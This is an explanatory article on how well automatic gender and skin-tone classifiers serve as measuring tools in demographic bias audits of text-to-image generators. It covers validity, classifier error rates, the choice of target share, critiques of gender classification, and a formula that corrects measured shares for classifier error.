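# The validity of automatic classifiers in demographic audits of generated images

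## What a demographic audit of generated images measures

An image generator, or text-to-image model, produces images from a written prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Google's Imagen and OpenAI's GPT Image. A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" does not mention gender, age or skin colour, but the picture has to show a doctor with a particular appearance. In a demographic audit, auditors run many prompts, sort the people in the pictures into groups, and publish each group's share as evidence that a generator is biased or that a newer version has improved. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers on the subject. Gender was a topic in 32 of them, and 23 of those 32 looked at occupations.

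Audits now cover thousands of images, and auditors usually use an auditing classifier to label each generated person, for example as "man" or "woman". The published share of each label therefore depends on both the image generator and the classifier.

### One audit, step by step

An auditor who wants to know how an image generator depicts doctors starts with a neutral prompt, one that leaves gender open. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, ran four such prompts 400 times each on two commercial generators. By the classifier's labels, GPT Image 1.5 produced 99.2 percent men for "a human being" and 27.5 percent for "someone". The share of men depends on the prompt as well as the generator, so careful auditors use several phrasings. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, using five prompt templates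 for each, such as "a photo of a" and "a headshot of a".

The auditor then runs the doctor prompt 100 times, because the same prompt produces a different picture each time. The share found in these images estimates the share over endless runs, with some sampling error. The usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of images. For a share of one half and 100 images, the margin is 9.8 percentage points, the figure Gupta and Brown give for each occupation. With 400 images it falls to 4.9 points, but a larger sample does not correct wrong labels.

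The next step is face detection. Suppose the detector finds one usable face in 92 of the 100 pictures, and the other eight show a back view, a crowd or a stethoscope on a desk. Such pictures are common. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* that human annotators could not determine the person's gender in 12.48 percent, on average, of 6,000 images from three generators. Auditors handle such pictures differently. Balestri kept the largest face in each picture. Google's technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) gives the feminine share only "of images with confident gender". Gupta and Brown switched off the face requirement in their software, so it returns a label even where it finds no face. Each rule changes the denominator, and if the discarded pictures differ from the rest (surgeons in masks, say), it also changes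 the share.

The auditing classifier now labels the 92 faces. Four kinds are in use:

- **Face attribute models** learn from labelled photographs of real people. FairFace predicts gender, age group and seven race categories; DeepFace, an open-source library, predicts gender, age and race.
- **CLIP** scores how well an image matches a text. The auditor compares its scores for "a man" and "a woman" and takes the higher.
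- **Vision-language models** answer written questions about an image, such as "Is this person male or female?"
- **Pixel colour methods** apply to skin tone only. Software isolates the skin, computes a representative colour and assigns it to the nearest step of a skin tone scale.

The older tools are still in use. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) uses FairFace to label 16 pictures of a "bookkeeper" before and after the generator is retrained. FairFace labels 13 as women and 3 as men before retraining, and 7 as women and 9 as men after it.

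If the classifier labels 69 of the 92 doctors as men and 23 as women, the auditor reports a share of 75 percent men, with a sampling margin of about 9 points. Pooling several prompts or generators can hide skews, because opposite skews cancel. Balestri's pooled total was 61.5 percent women, but Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced 93.7 percent women and GPT Image 1.5 produced 29.4 percent. Gupta and Brown avoid this cancellation by taking each occupation's distance from 50 percent before averaging. Google also reports the share of prompts that gave images of only one gender. That share fell from 50 percent for Imagen 2 to about 15 percent for Imagen 3, while the overall masculine share moved only from 67.3 to 62.5 percent.

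Last, the auditor compares the share with a target and draws a conclusion. If the target is equal shares of women and men, women are 25 points short. If the target is the share of women among working doctors, which we suppose is 40 percent, they are 15 points short, and the auditor writes that the generator under-represents women doctors by 15 points.

Some auditors compare a generator with its predecessor. Google generated 100 images for each of 140 professions and found 36 percent perceived as feminine for Imagen 3, against 30 percent for Imagen 2. Gupta and Brown tested four versions of Stable Diffusion and conclude that the third, SDXL, is more skewed than the first, with 81.0 percent men against 77.0 percent. These comparisons assume that the classifier errs equally often, and in the same direction, on both sets of images. If error rates differ between groups, prompts, styles or generators,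 this differential error could produce a four-point gap even when both generators depict the same mix of people.

### What the label stands for

An audit of generated images can measure perceived attributes, meaning how a depicted person looks to viewers. The label on a photograph of a living doctor could be checked against the doctor's own account, but a generated doctor has no account, birth date or actual skin to check a label against. Wan and colleagues say that synthesized individuals have no internal identities, so viewers can perceive only a presentation.

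This leaves three candidates for the reference label, the label that counts as correct when someone tests a classifier. The first is what viewers see, which the auditor records by showing the 92 faces to people and collecting their judgements. This fits the purpose of most audits, since any effect a skewed set of pictures has on its audience comes through what the audience sees. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, ask "perceived by whom?" and recommend annotators whose background fits the setting, such as recruiters where the study concerns résumés.

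An auditor can also take the correct label from the prompt, such as "female" for "a female doctor", without paying raters. But generators do not always follow prompts. If the picture shows a man, a classifier that labels it "man" is correct but is counted as wrong. This method also doesn't work for the neutral prompts on which audits rely, because they don't specify a gender.

The third candidate is what a real person would report. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that measurements of race or gender should ideally come from self-report. Generated people cannot self-report, but many audits compare them with a target based on real people's self-reports. Labour statistics, for example, count workers who say they are women. An auditor who compares these statistics with a classifier's labels is comparing reported gender in one population with perceived gender in another.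 Reported and perceived categories usually agree for gender but agree less well for race, where the comparison needs more care.

In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues proposed an audit that uses no identity labels. They argue that artificial depictions of fictive humans have "no inherent gender or ethnicity", and that assigning one is a badly specified task. They wrote 68 prompts that combined four gender phrases ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" and the unspecified "person") with 17 ethnicity phrases, and generated 2,040 portraits with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and Dall·E 2. A vision-language model converted each portrait into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. A clustering algorithm then used the embeddings to group the portraits into 24 clusters. Finally, they generated pictures for 146 professions and recorded which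 cluster each picture fell into.

Each region is described only by the prompts that produced its portraits. The largest held 40.1 percent of the profession pictures, and its portraits came mostly from prompts with "man" or no gender phrase and with "White", "Caucasian" or no ethnicity phrase. To compare generators, Luccioni and colleagues sorted the professions into fifths by the percentage of their US workers who are women. In the middle fifth, where women make up 47.1 percent of workers, 6.0 percent of Dall·E 2's pictures and 32.2 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's fell into regions where "woman" was a leading phrase.

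Dong and Wang credit this method with sidestepping some implications of direct classification, but they doubt that anyone can avoid prediction entirely. They count a cluster as a gender prediction if it stands in for gender when someone draws conclusions. The comparison by fifths supports their view, because it sets the share of pictures in "woman" regions beside the percentage of women in a workforce and so uses region membership as a gender label. That label is imprecise. The second-largest region draws on prompts with "non-binary" as well as "woman", and a picture outside all the "woman" regions may still look like a woman to most viewers. The method is good for finding patterns that nobody thought to name in advance. Its users still need to know how often it sorts pictures wrongly, and this is harder to establish than with direct classification because a region has no agreed meaning against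 which to check a picture.

Dong and Wang distinguish validity, whether a measurement captures what it should, from legitimacy, whether a prediction deserves any authority over a person's gender. They consider all gender prediction illegitimate to some degree because it restricts people's freedom to determine their own gender. Predicting gender in generated images does less harm because there is no one to misgender, but it still reinforces the idea that gender is binary and can be read from a face. They would accept predicted labels only in aggregate, for purposes such as measuring disparities, and only where no reasonable alternative exists. In the doctors example, this allows a statement about the share of men among the 92 pictures but gives no authority to the label on any single picture.

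### Validity, reliability and the confusion matrix

Jacobs and Wallach introduced computer scientists to terms that social scientists have long used for such problems. A construct is what one wants to measure, and it often can't be observed directly, as with socioeconomic status. An operationalization is the procedure that produces a number for it. In the example, the construct is the share of doctors whom viewers would take for men, and the operationalization is the share of detected faces that the classifier labels "man". People easily confuse the two, and Jacobs and Wallach trace many harms to that confusion.

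Reliability is whether repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same answer. A fixed classifier will normally return the same label when run twice on the same file, so that test shows little. Cropping or resizing the image before running the classifier again is more informative, as is checking whether two human viewers agree.

Construct validity is whether a measurement captures what it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree that needs several kinds of argument, and three of the seven aspects they list apply directly to the images of doctors. Content validity is whether the procedure covers the whole construct. Viewers judge gender from hair, clothes and build, much of which a tight face crop removes. Convergent validity is agreement with other measurements of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure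 gives false security, and two classifiers trained on similar photographs may well make the same mistakes. Discriminant validity fails when the labels track something other than the intended construct. Dong and Wang cite work by Meister and colleagues in which background colours predicted gender even with the person removed from the picture.

The set of permitted labels also matters for content validity. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), the vision-language model InternVL2-8B could label people "nonbinary" and did so for 332 of 5,675,715 depicted people. That count cannot show whether such depictions are rare or the model rarely uses the word.

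*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, associates random errors with reliability and systematic errors with validity. Averaging removes only the random errors. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with heights on dating websites, where both men and women exaggerate but men do so more often and by more. A larger sample of profiles would make the estimated heights more precise but would not correct for the exaggeration.

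The standard tool for finding systematic error in a classifier is the confusion matrix, a table showing how often each true class receives each label. Suppose the auditor asks viewers about the 92 doctors and takes their judgement as the reference label:

| Viewers' label | Classifier: man | Classifier: woman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| Woman | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 69 | 23 | 92 |

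The classifier agrees with the viewers on 81 of 92 pictures, or 88 percent, but it is much less accurate for women than for men. Its class accuracy, the share of images truly in one class that it labels correctly, is 97 percent for men and 70 percent for women. Because it labeled nine women as men and only two men as women, the audit reports 75 percent men where viewers see 67 percent. By the viewers' labels, women fall about 7 points short of the assumed workforce figure, but the auditor published a shortfall of 15 points.

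Overall accuracy would not have revealed this error. If the classifier had also mislabelled nine men as women, its agreement with the viewers would have dropped to 80 percent, but its reported share would have been exactly right. A reported share is wrong when the classifier makes more errors in one direction than in the other. An auditor who knows the classifier's accuracy for each class can correct the share with a formula, provided that those accuracies hold for the pictures being audited.

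### The choice of target

Even a perfect classifier could not settle what the share ought to be. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, distinguish demographic parity, which requires equal shares regardless of real-world proportions, from proportional representation, which uses census or labour statistics as its standard. This choice alone can determine the verdict. In Gupta and Brown's data, 45 percent of the teachers drawn by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium are labelled "man". That is close to equal shares, but it leaves women 19 points below their 74 percent share of the American teaching workforce. The same generator's pilots are 98 percent men, 48 points from equality but only 7 from the workforce figure.

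Targets taken from labour statistics also depend on which jobs are grouped under one word. Gupta and Brown use 46 percent women as the target for "cleaner", a weighted average of janitors (about 29 percent) and housekeeping cleaners (about 89 percent). Their 48 percent target for "scientist" includes both physicists (about 20 percent) and psychologists (about 75 percent). The prompt doesn't specify which of these jobs the picture should show.

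Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over fairness metrics are disagreements about values expressed in mathematical terms. The choice between equal shares and workforce shares as an audit's target is one such disagreement, and testing a classifier cannot settle it. Classifier error is an empirical problem that remains whichever target the auditors choose.

To decide whether a generator passes or fails, an auditor has to compare the measured share with a target. Smith and colleagues call for explicit limits, having found that most studies name a target without saying how far from it is too far. If the target for the doctors were 40 percent women, with a tolerance of 10 points either way, the same 92 pictures would fail by the classifier's labels, which put the share of women at 25 percent, and pass by the viewers' labels, which put it at 33 percent.

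## Seven gender detectors tested on 6,000 labelled images

In a study for the 2025 ACM Multimedia conference, Lyu and colleagues labelled 6,000 generated images by hand, ran seven gender detectors on them, and compared the bias each detector measured with the bias in the hand labels. They use "detector" to mean the auditing classifier together with any rule for discarding images it cannot use. Earlier papers had reported that such tools matched human judgement on 98 or 99.2 percent of images.

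### The images and the two bias scores

The pictures came from SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3) and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, three generators that anyone can download. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 prompts and made 20 pictures per prompt with each generator. Every prompt began with "a photo of one real person" and added a profession (40 prompts), a personality trait (30), or an activity, object or place (10 each).

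Two annotators independently labelled each picture as male, female or "low quality", meaning that they could not tell the person's gender. Some of these pictures show several people, some show nobody, and some show a person from behind. The annotators then discussed their differences and labelled a picture low quality if they still disagreed. Their agreement was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They labelled 63.5 percent of the pictures male and 24.0 percent female, and set aside the remaining 12.5 percent as low quality. The low-quality share was 18.3 percent for SDXL, 12.0 percent for Dreamlike and 7.2 percent for SD3.

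Lyu and colleagues summarize each generator with a single model bias score. For a prompt that produces m pictures of men and f pictures of women, they compute |m − f| / (m + f), then average the result over all 100 prompts. A score of 0 means an even split on every prompt, and 1 means each prompt produced pictures of only one gender. Like Gupta and Brown's measure, the score ignores direction, so a skew toward men on one prompt cannot cancel a skew toward women on another.

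The signed prompt bias score is (m − f) divided by the number of usable pictures, and it runs from −1 (all women) to +1 (all men). Lyu and colleagues average the absolute difference between a detector's score and the hand-labelled score across prompts. With 20 usable pictures, mislabelling one woman as a man shifts a prompt's score by 0.1.

The hand labels give SDXL a model bias score of 0.752, SD3 0.730 and Dreamlike 0.631. Of the 300 combinations of prompt and generator, 95 produced only images of men and six produced an exactly even split between men and women. The prompt "Housekeeper" produced only images of women on all three generators.

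Even a generator that drew men and women with equal probability would have an average model bias score of about 0.18, not 0, because the 20 pictures for each prompt would rarely split exactly ten to ten. The average would be higher with fewer pictures per prompt.

### Errors from discarding pictures

A detector can go wrong at two steps. In filtering, it may keep pictures in which nobody could judge gender, or discard usable ones. In classification, it may mislabel a usable picture. Lyu and colleagues measured the two steps separately. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last three columns show how far each detector's model bias score lies above or below the hand-labelled one.

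| Detector | Usable pictures kept | Unusable pictures discarded | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women | SDXL | SD3 | Dreamlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.0 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 90.2 | −8.8 | −4.0 | −4.9 |
| CLIP-Prob | 19.1 | 98.1 | 99.7 | 94.3 | +9.0 | +8.8 | +27.0 |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.2 | 45.1 | 96.5 | 37.4 | +8.1 | +4.7 | +13.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7 | 38.3 | 98.8 | 88.3 | +5.9 | +3.4 | +4.9 |
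| Face++ | 97.9 | 71.2 | 98.1 | 77.1 | +2.1 | none | −5.9 |
| MiVOLO | 98.9 | 15.0 | 98.8 | 81.4 | +0.9 | −1.9 | −2.9 |
| FairFace | 98.4 | 71.6 | 98.7 | 88.3 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −5.6 |

CLIP-Prob's accuracy figure is misleading on its own. The method first runs a face detector and discards pictures without a face. CLIP then compares each remaining picture with "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and CLIP-Prob discards the picture if CLIP's confidence in the better match is below 90 percent. It correctly classifies 98.2 percent of the pictures it keeps, the best result of the seven detectors, but it keeps only 19.06 percent of the usable pictures and discards more than 4,200. It also overstates the bias of all three generators. For Dreamlike it gives 0.801, which is 26.95 percent higher than the 0.631 from the hand labels. An auditor who relied on CLIP-Prob would rank Dreamlike as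 more biased than SD3, although Dreamlike is clearly the least biased of the three according to the hand labels.

Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the lost pictures, and their figures suggest a mechanism. A detector's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies on men and on women, weighted by how many of each it kept. CLIP-Prob's three accuracies are consistent with each other only if about 72 percent of the pictures it kept show men. The share among all usable pictures is 73 percent, so the filter hardly changed the overall mix of men and women. But it cut the number of pictures per prompt from about 17 to between three and four. Three pictures cannot split evenly, so the lowest possible score for such a prompt is 0.33, and a generator with no preference would average 0.5. This inflation is greatest where prompts give a mixture of men and women, which would explain why Dreamlike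 is affected most. The confidence rule may add to the inflation if CLIP assigns higher confidence to people who fit the stereotype for their prompt.

BLIP-2, a vision-language model, answered a question about the person's gender for only 63.7 percent of the usable pictures. The same calculation implies that 78 percent of the pictures it answered for show men, so it answered for about 69 percent of the men and only half of the women. An auditor who dropped the unanswered pictures would report too few women even if every answer were correct.

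Plain CLIP has the opposite fault. It discards nothing and labels every picture "male" or "female", including pictures of empty rooms. Gupta and Brown's DeepFace setting has the same effect. CLIP understates bias for all three generators, and its error grows with the share of unusable pictures: 4.0 percent for SD3, 4.9 percent for Dreamlike and 8.8 percent for SDXL. The most likely reason is that its labels are more evenly divided for pictures without a clear person than for faces. The error is large enough to reverse the ranking of SDXL and SD3. CLIP scores SDXL at 0.686 and SD3 at 0.701, although SDXL is more biased according to the hand labels. A generator can therefore look fairer only because more of its pictures don't show a person clearly.

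### Errors on men and on women

All seven detectors are more accurate on men than on women. FairFace correctly labels 98.69 percent of men and 88.26 percent of women, so it mislabels about one woman in nine. Face++, a commercial service, mislabels almost one woman in four. It returned no predictions for SD3's pictures.

The error in the estimated share of women depends on how many women a generator draws. According to the hand labels, 44.5 percent of Dreamlike's usable pictures show women, against 15.8 percent of SDXL's. If FairFace were equally accurate on both generators, its estimates would be about 40 percent for Dreamlike, which is more than four points too low, and 15 percent for SDXL, which is less than one point too low. An auditor would then put the gap between the two generators at 25 points instead of 29.

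A detector can mislabel many images and still give a nearly correct model bias score. Mislabelling a woman as a man makes a prompt that mostly gives men look more skewed than it is, and a prompt that mostly gives women look less skewed. SDXL has few prompts of the second kind, and FairFace, Face++ and MiVOLO all overstate its bias slightly. They understate the bias of Dreamlike, which has many such prompts. The two effects can also cancel within one generator. MiVOLO, a model built to estimate age and gender, comes within 3 percent of the hand-labelled score for every generator, although it mislabels nearly one woman in five and fails to filter out 85 percent of the unusable pictures. It is much less accurate on individual prompts. Its average gap on Dreamlike is 0.209, equivalent to about two wrong labels in 20, compared with 0.108 for FairFace. FairFace is therefore the better of the two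 for measuring bias in a specific prompt, such as one for doctors.

CLIP-Uncertain uses the same model as plain CLIP but matches pictures to different phrases, which describe "a person who looks like a man", one who looks like a woman, and one of uncertain gender. Plain CLIP labelled 90.2 percent of women correctly, while CLIP-Uncertain correctly labelled 37.4 percent of the women it kept. The two sets of pictures are not identical, but a drop this large suggests that an auditor should test the exact phrases as well as the model.

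### Combining a face detector with CLIP

The detectors built on face detection were good at discarding unusable pictures, and CLIP was good at telling men from women. Lyu and colleagues combined the two in CLIP-Enhance. It first discards pictures in which FairFace's face detector finds no clear face. Then an object detector, YOLOv8, draws a box around each person. If the second-largest box is more than half the size of the largest, CLIP-Enhance discards the picture because it has no obvious main subject. Otherwise it crops the picture to the main subject and uses CLIP to label it.

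CLIP-Enhance keeps 97.5 percent of the usable pictures and discards 82.91 percent of the unusable ones, compared with 71.56 percent for FairFace. Its model bias scores are 0.53 percent too high for SDXL, 1.23 percent too low for SD3 and 0.47 percent too low for Dreamlike. It has the smallest average gap per prompt on every generator, between 0.048 and 0.073.

CLIP-Enhance still assigns a gender to about 128 of the 749 unusable pictures, and it mislabels 7.6 percent of women compared with 1.1 percent of men. At those error rates, it would report women in about 42 percent of Dreamlike's usable pictures instead of 44.5 percent, even though its model bias score is nearly perfect. It could do less well on a new generator, because Lyu and colleagues designed it after studying the other detectors' mistakes on these 6,000 pictures and then scored it on the same pictures.

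A more recent test found higher accuracies for the classification step. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used two newer generators, FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with prompts that specify race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". Taking the prompt as the reference label, it found FairFace and CLIP more than 99 percent accurate on gender and DeepFace 93 percent accurate. These images are probably easy to classify because the prompts specify gender, whereas a prompt such as "a firefighter" may produce a face obscured by a helmet and soot. The test supports using FairFace or CLIP on clear faces from newer generators, but it did not measure their accuracy on images from the neutral prompts that audits use.

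### How good are the hand labels?

Lyu and colleagues judge every detector against two people's labels, and those people did not always agree. The kappa of 0.86 between them, given the proportions of labels in this study, corresponds to disagreement on roughly 6 or 7 percent of pictures. That is more than FairFace's overall error rate of 4.2 percent on the usable pictures it kept. Discussion will have settled many of the disagreements, but differences of about a percentage point between the better detectors should still carry little weight.

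*EquiSteer* (2026) reported closer agreement on gender than Lyu and colleagues did. Its two annotators labelled pictures of people in eight professions, and their kappa was at least 0.98 for binary gender and between 0.71 and 0.73 for race, which had five categories. Lyu and colleagues used a wider range of prompts, and their annotators also had to decide whether each picture was usable, which may explain their lower agreement on gender. Both studies suggest that raters can label perceived gender in generated pictures fairly reliably, at least when they share a background and have two main options.

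The decision to treat a picture as unusable looks less reliable. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) labelled 15,000 pictures of hospital staff by hand and replaced only 68, because they showed both men and women or nobody. SDXL was one of its six generators. Even if all 68 had come from SDXL, they would be less than 3 percent of its pictures, while Lyu and colleagues set aside 18.3 percent. The two studies used different prompts and different rules for excluding pictures. Where a surgical mask or head covering hid part of the face, *Beyond the Prompt* decided the gender by vote, and it reports that the voters always agreed. People and software may also differ on which pictures are too ambiguous to label. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), a human rater and an AI judge disagreed mostly on pictures with ambiguous cues, such as an obscured face, and the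 human was more willing to infer a gender.

When one annotator sees a man and the other sees a woman, the person may simply look androgynous. Lyu and colleagues' rule for disputed pictures puts such images in the same category as empty rooms and turned backs, and their published shares do not separate the groups. The rule probably had little effect on the balance between men and women, because generators seem to draw androgynous people rarely. *Beyond the Prompt* reports none among its 15,000 pictures and describes "strongly marked sex characteristics" throughout. If generators almost never draw androgynous people, that is a finding about how they depict gender, and an audit that removes every doubtful case could not detect it. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that gender is a spectrum and say they used two categories because the detectors support no others.

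### The case against classifying gender

Some critics object to the categories themselves, however accurately a detector assigns them. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined 58 papers on automatic gender recognition from seven leading journals and conferences. Of these, 94.8 percent treated gender as binary, 72.4 percent as unchangeable, and 60.3 percent as visible in the body. Keyes also examined 12 papers that used the technology to study people, mostly on social networks, and none discussed the limits of its model of gender.

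Keyes's central argument is that gender is a matter of self-knowledge. Trans people know that their gender differs from the one others assigned them. A classifier assigns gender from the outside, so it measures the wrong thing however much data its makers collect. Keyes rejects the obvious remedy of adding trans people to the training data. This might lower the classifier's error rate, but its labels would still override what people know about themselves.

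Keyes describes three kinds of harm. A gender-recognition system at a bathroom door could lead security staff or the police to confront a trans person. A billboard that switches to advertising dresses as a trans man walks past shows him that he has been classified as a woman. Researchers who use a tool with only two gender labels will tend to produce research that includes only two genders. Keyes advises designers not to use the technology and researchers to rely on what people say about their own gender.

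Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, measured how often the gender labels from commercial services differ from people's own descriptions. They collected 2,450 Instagram portraits, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags people had put on their own pictures, and ran them through services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the services correctly classified 98.3 percent of the pictures tagged #woman, 97.6 percent of those tagged #man, 87.3 percent of those tagged #transwoman and 70.5 percent of those tagged #transman. The researchers set accuracy at zero for #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary without a test, because the services could return only male or female. In 2018, the *Gender Shades* audit had found that such services made more errors on darker-skinned women.

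The study compared the services' labels with people's self-described gender, which matters when applying its figures to generated images. When a service mislabelled a trans man, it may have misread his appearance or labelled him as most strangers would. Microsoft's service plainly misread appearance when it classified a bearded trans man as female. The 70.5 percent is how often the services' labels matched trans men's self-described gender, and a test against viewers' impressions could give a different number.

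Scheuerman and colleagues conclude that the services rest on the assumption that "presentation equals gender". They propose that developers replace gender labels with labels for visible features, such as beards, makeup or dress. For example, it is more useful for a cosmetics company to know who wears makeup than who is a woman.

Two large vendors have since withdrawn gender labels. Google did so in 2020, as VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* reported. A spokesperson said that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and cited the company's principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias. The change was modest, because Google had never offered a dedicated gender classifier. It replaced "man" and "woman", two of the many labels its software could attach to a picture, with "person".

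Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, from June 2022, announces that the company's face analysis service will stop predicting emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had until June 30, 2023. The main reason it gives is that customers could misuse the predictions to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. It mentions the lack of an agreed definition only for emotions. Microsoft kept the predictions for accessibility tools such as its Seeing AI app. The withdrawal covers beards and makeup, two of the features that Scheuerman and colleagues had suggested as a substitute for gender labels.

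Amazon still offers gender prediction through its Rekognition service. *Gender*, an AWS documentation page, describes the output as a prediction of male or female based on a face's appearance and tells customers not to use it to determine anyone's gender identity. It gives the example of a male actor in a long-haired wig, whom the software might label female. AWS recommends using the predictions for group statistics that don't identify individuals. An audit of generated images uses them in this way.

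### Do the objections hold for people who do not exist?

Google's reason is much weaker for generated images, because the people in them have no gender apart from how they look. Dong and Wang point out that an auditor who wants to report that generated managers disproportionately "look like men" has to define what looking like a man means. Google itself counts people perceived as feminine in its Imagen 3 report.

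The worry about misuse is also weaker for generated images, because the people in them don't exist and can't be refused a service. But a classifier that works on generated faces generally works on photographs of real ones too, and auditors who use and improve such tools help keep them available. That risk is something to weigh against the value of the audit, though it doesn't affect whether the labels are correct.

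Keyes's point about erasure applies here almost unchanged. A generator that drew ten men and ten women for every prompt, and never anyone whose gender viewers would be unsure of, would get a perfect model bias score of 0. Developers who adjusted their generators to improve that score would have no incentive to depict such people.

The errors that Scheuerman and colleagues found could also occur with generated images. They suspect that the services were trained on photographs of people with conventional presentations. If so, a classifier may misclassify generated people with unconventional presentations, and its accuracy on plumbers and nurses would not show how accurate it is on "a nonbinary person" or "a drag performer". An auditor who compares such prompts needs hand labels for each prompt.

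A narrower claim survives these objections. Gupta and Brown call DeepFace's label a proxy for "perceived gender presentation", which is testable because other people can look at the same pictures and disagree. However, two annotators from one laboratory are a small sample of the people who will see the pictures, and the label set should include an option for viewers who cannot tell.

For some purposes, auditors can label visible features instead of gender. An auditor could report how many generated doctors have beards or wear makeup, and would learn something about stereotypes that a count of men and women misses. But an auditor who then treats makeup as a sign of women is classifying gender again, with a less accurate test.

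Current models can use a fuller set of labels. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used three vision-language models to label people in a large collection of web images that developers use to train image models. The options were male, female, mixed (for groups) and unclear, and the models were instructed to answer only if they were sure. Their agreement over three million image regions was 0.735 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters. That is lower than the agreement between human raters in the studies of generated pictures, although web images are also more varied. As the paper acknowledges, the options still don't include a label for someone who clearly presents as nonbinary. An "unclear" option also needs testing like any other label, as CLIP-Uncertain's results for women show.

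Auditors could report what they now discard, even without better software. The annotators saw a man in 49 percent of Dreamlike's 2,000 pictures and a woman in 39 percent, and made no judgement in the other 12 percent. Auditors usually drop this last group and report 56 percent men. If they gave all three figures and counted disputed faces separately from pictures that show no face, readers could see how much the result depends on the discarded pictures.

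## Correcting a measured share for classifier error

Auditors can correct a measured share for classifier error with a short formula that epidemiologists have used for decades. The formula requires the classifier's error rates on the images under audit, but auditors often use rates measured on other images.

### How large the error is

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) was the first paper to measure this error on generated images that people had labelled. The researchers collected about 9,000 faces each from StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin take no written prompt and produce random faces resembling the celebrity photographs in their training set, CelebA-HQ. Four workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each picture, and the majority label became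 the reference label. All four agreed on 97 percent of the faces from StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin and 99 percent of those from Stable Diffusion. The researchers discarded the few pictures that workers marked as unidentifiable.

Women make up 64.2 percent of StyleGAN2's faces, according to the hand labels. The researchers ran ResNet-18, a standard image classifier they had trained on celebrity photographs, on 30 random batches of 400 faces. It was about 97 percent accurate on average but classified only 61.0 percent of the faces as women. That is 3.2 percentage points too low, which the paper gives as an error of 4.98 percent relative to the true share. A weaker classifier, VGG-16, was 86 percent accurate and classified 53.2 percent of the faces as women, so an auditor using it would have called StyleGAN2 nearly balanced.

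### The formula and its inverse

Let p be the true share of women, a0 the class accuracy for women and a1 the class accuracy for men. The label "woman" appears when the classifier recognises a woman, which happens in p·a0 of all pictures, and when it mislabels a man, which happens in (1 − p)·(1 − a1) of them. So:

measured share = p·a0 + (1 − p)·(1 − a1)

ResNet-18 had class accuracies of 0.947 for women and 0.983 for men on photographs. With p = 0.642, the recognised women contribute 0.608 and the mislabelled men 0.006. The formula therefore predicts a measured share of 0.614, close to the 0.610 that ResNet-18 reported. Solving for p gives the correction:

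p = (measured share − (1 − a1)) / (a0 + a1 − 1)

For StyleGAN2, the corrected share is (0.610 − 0.017) / 0.930 = 0.638, compared with a hand-labelled share of 0.642. The correction reduces the error from 3.2 percentage points to 0.4. Teo and colleagues call their method CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement).

A few of the paper's other corrected shares don't follow from the class accuracies it prints. For VGG-16 on StyleGAN2, the formula gives 62.6 percent women, but the paper reports 63.6. For Stable Diffusion's images of "an individual", CLIP classified 20.3 percent as women, compared with 18.6 percent in the hand labels. The formula corrects CLIP's share to 18.3 percent, but the paper reports 18.7. With either set of figures, the correction removes most of the error.

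CLIP reported too many women for Stable Diffusion, while ResNet-18 reported too few for StyleGAN2. The direction of the error depends on the true share as well as on the classifier. The two kinds of mistake cancel when p equals (1 − a1) / (2 − a0 − a1), and the measured share always lies between that point and the true share. For ResNet-18 the point is 24 percent women, so it understates any higher share. For CLIP, with accuracies of 0.998 for women and 0.975 for men, the point is 93 percent, so CLIP overstates the share of women for almost every prompt. *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo and Cheung, 2021) had already described this "pinching effect" in simulations with real photographs, where less accurate classifiers made very biased generators look fairer and balanced ones look less fair.

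The correction is much older than CLEAM. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, credit it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In medicine, a0 is the test's sensitivity and a1 its specificity. Teo and colleagues do not cite the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Their contribution is the labelled images, which they used to show that the error is large enough to matter and that the formula removes most of it.

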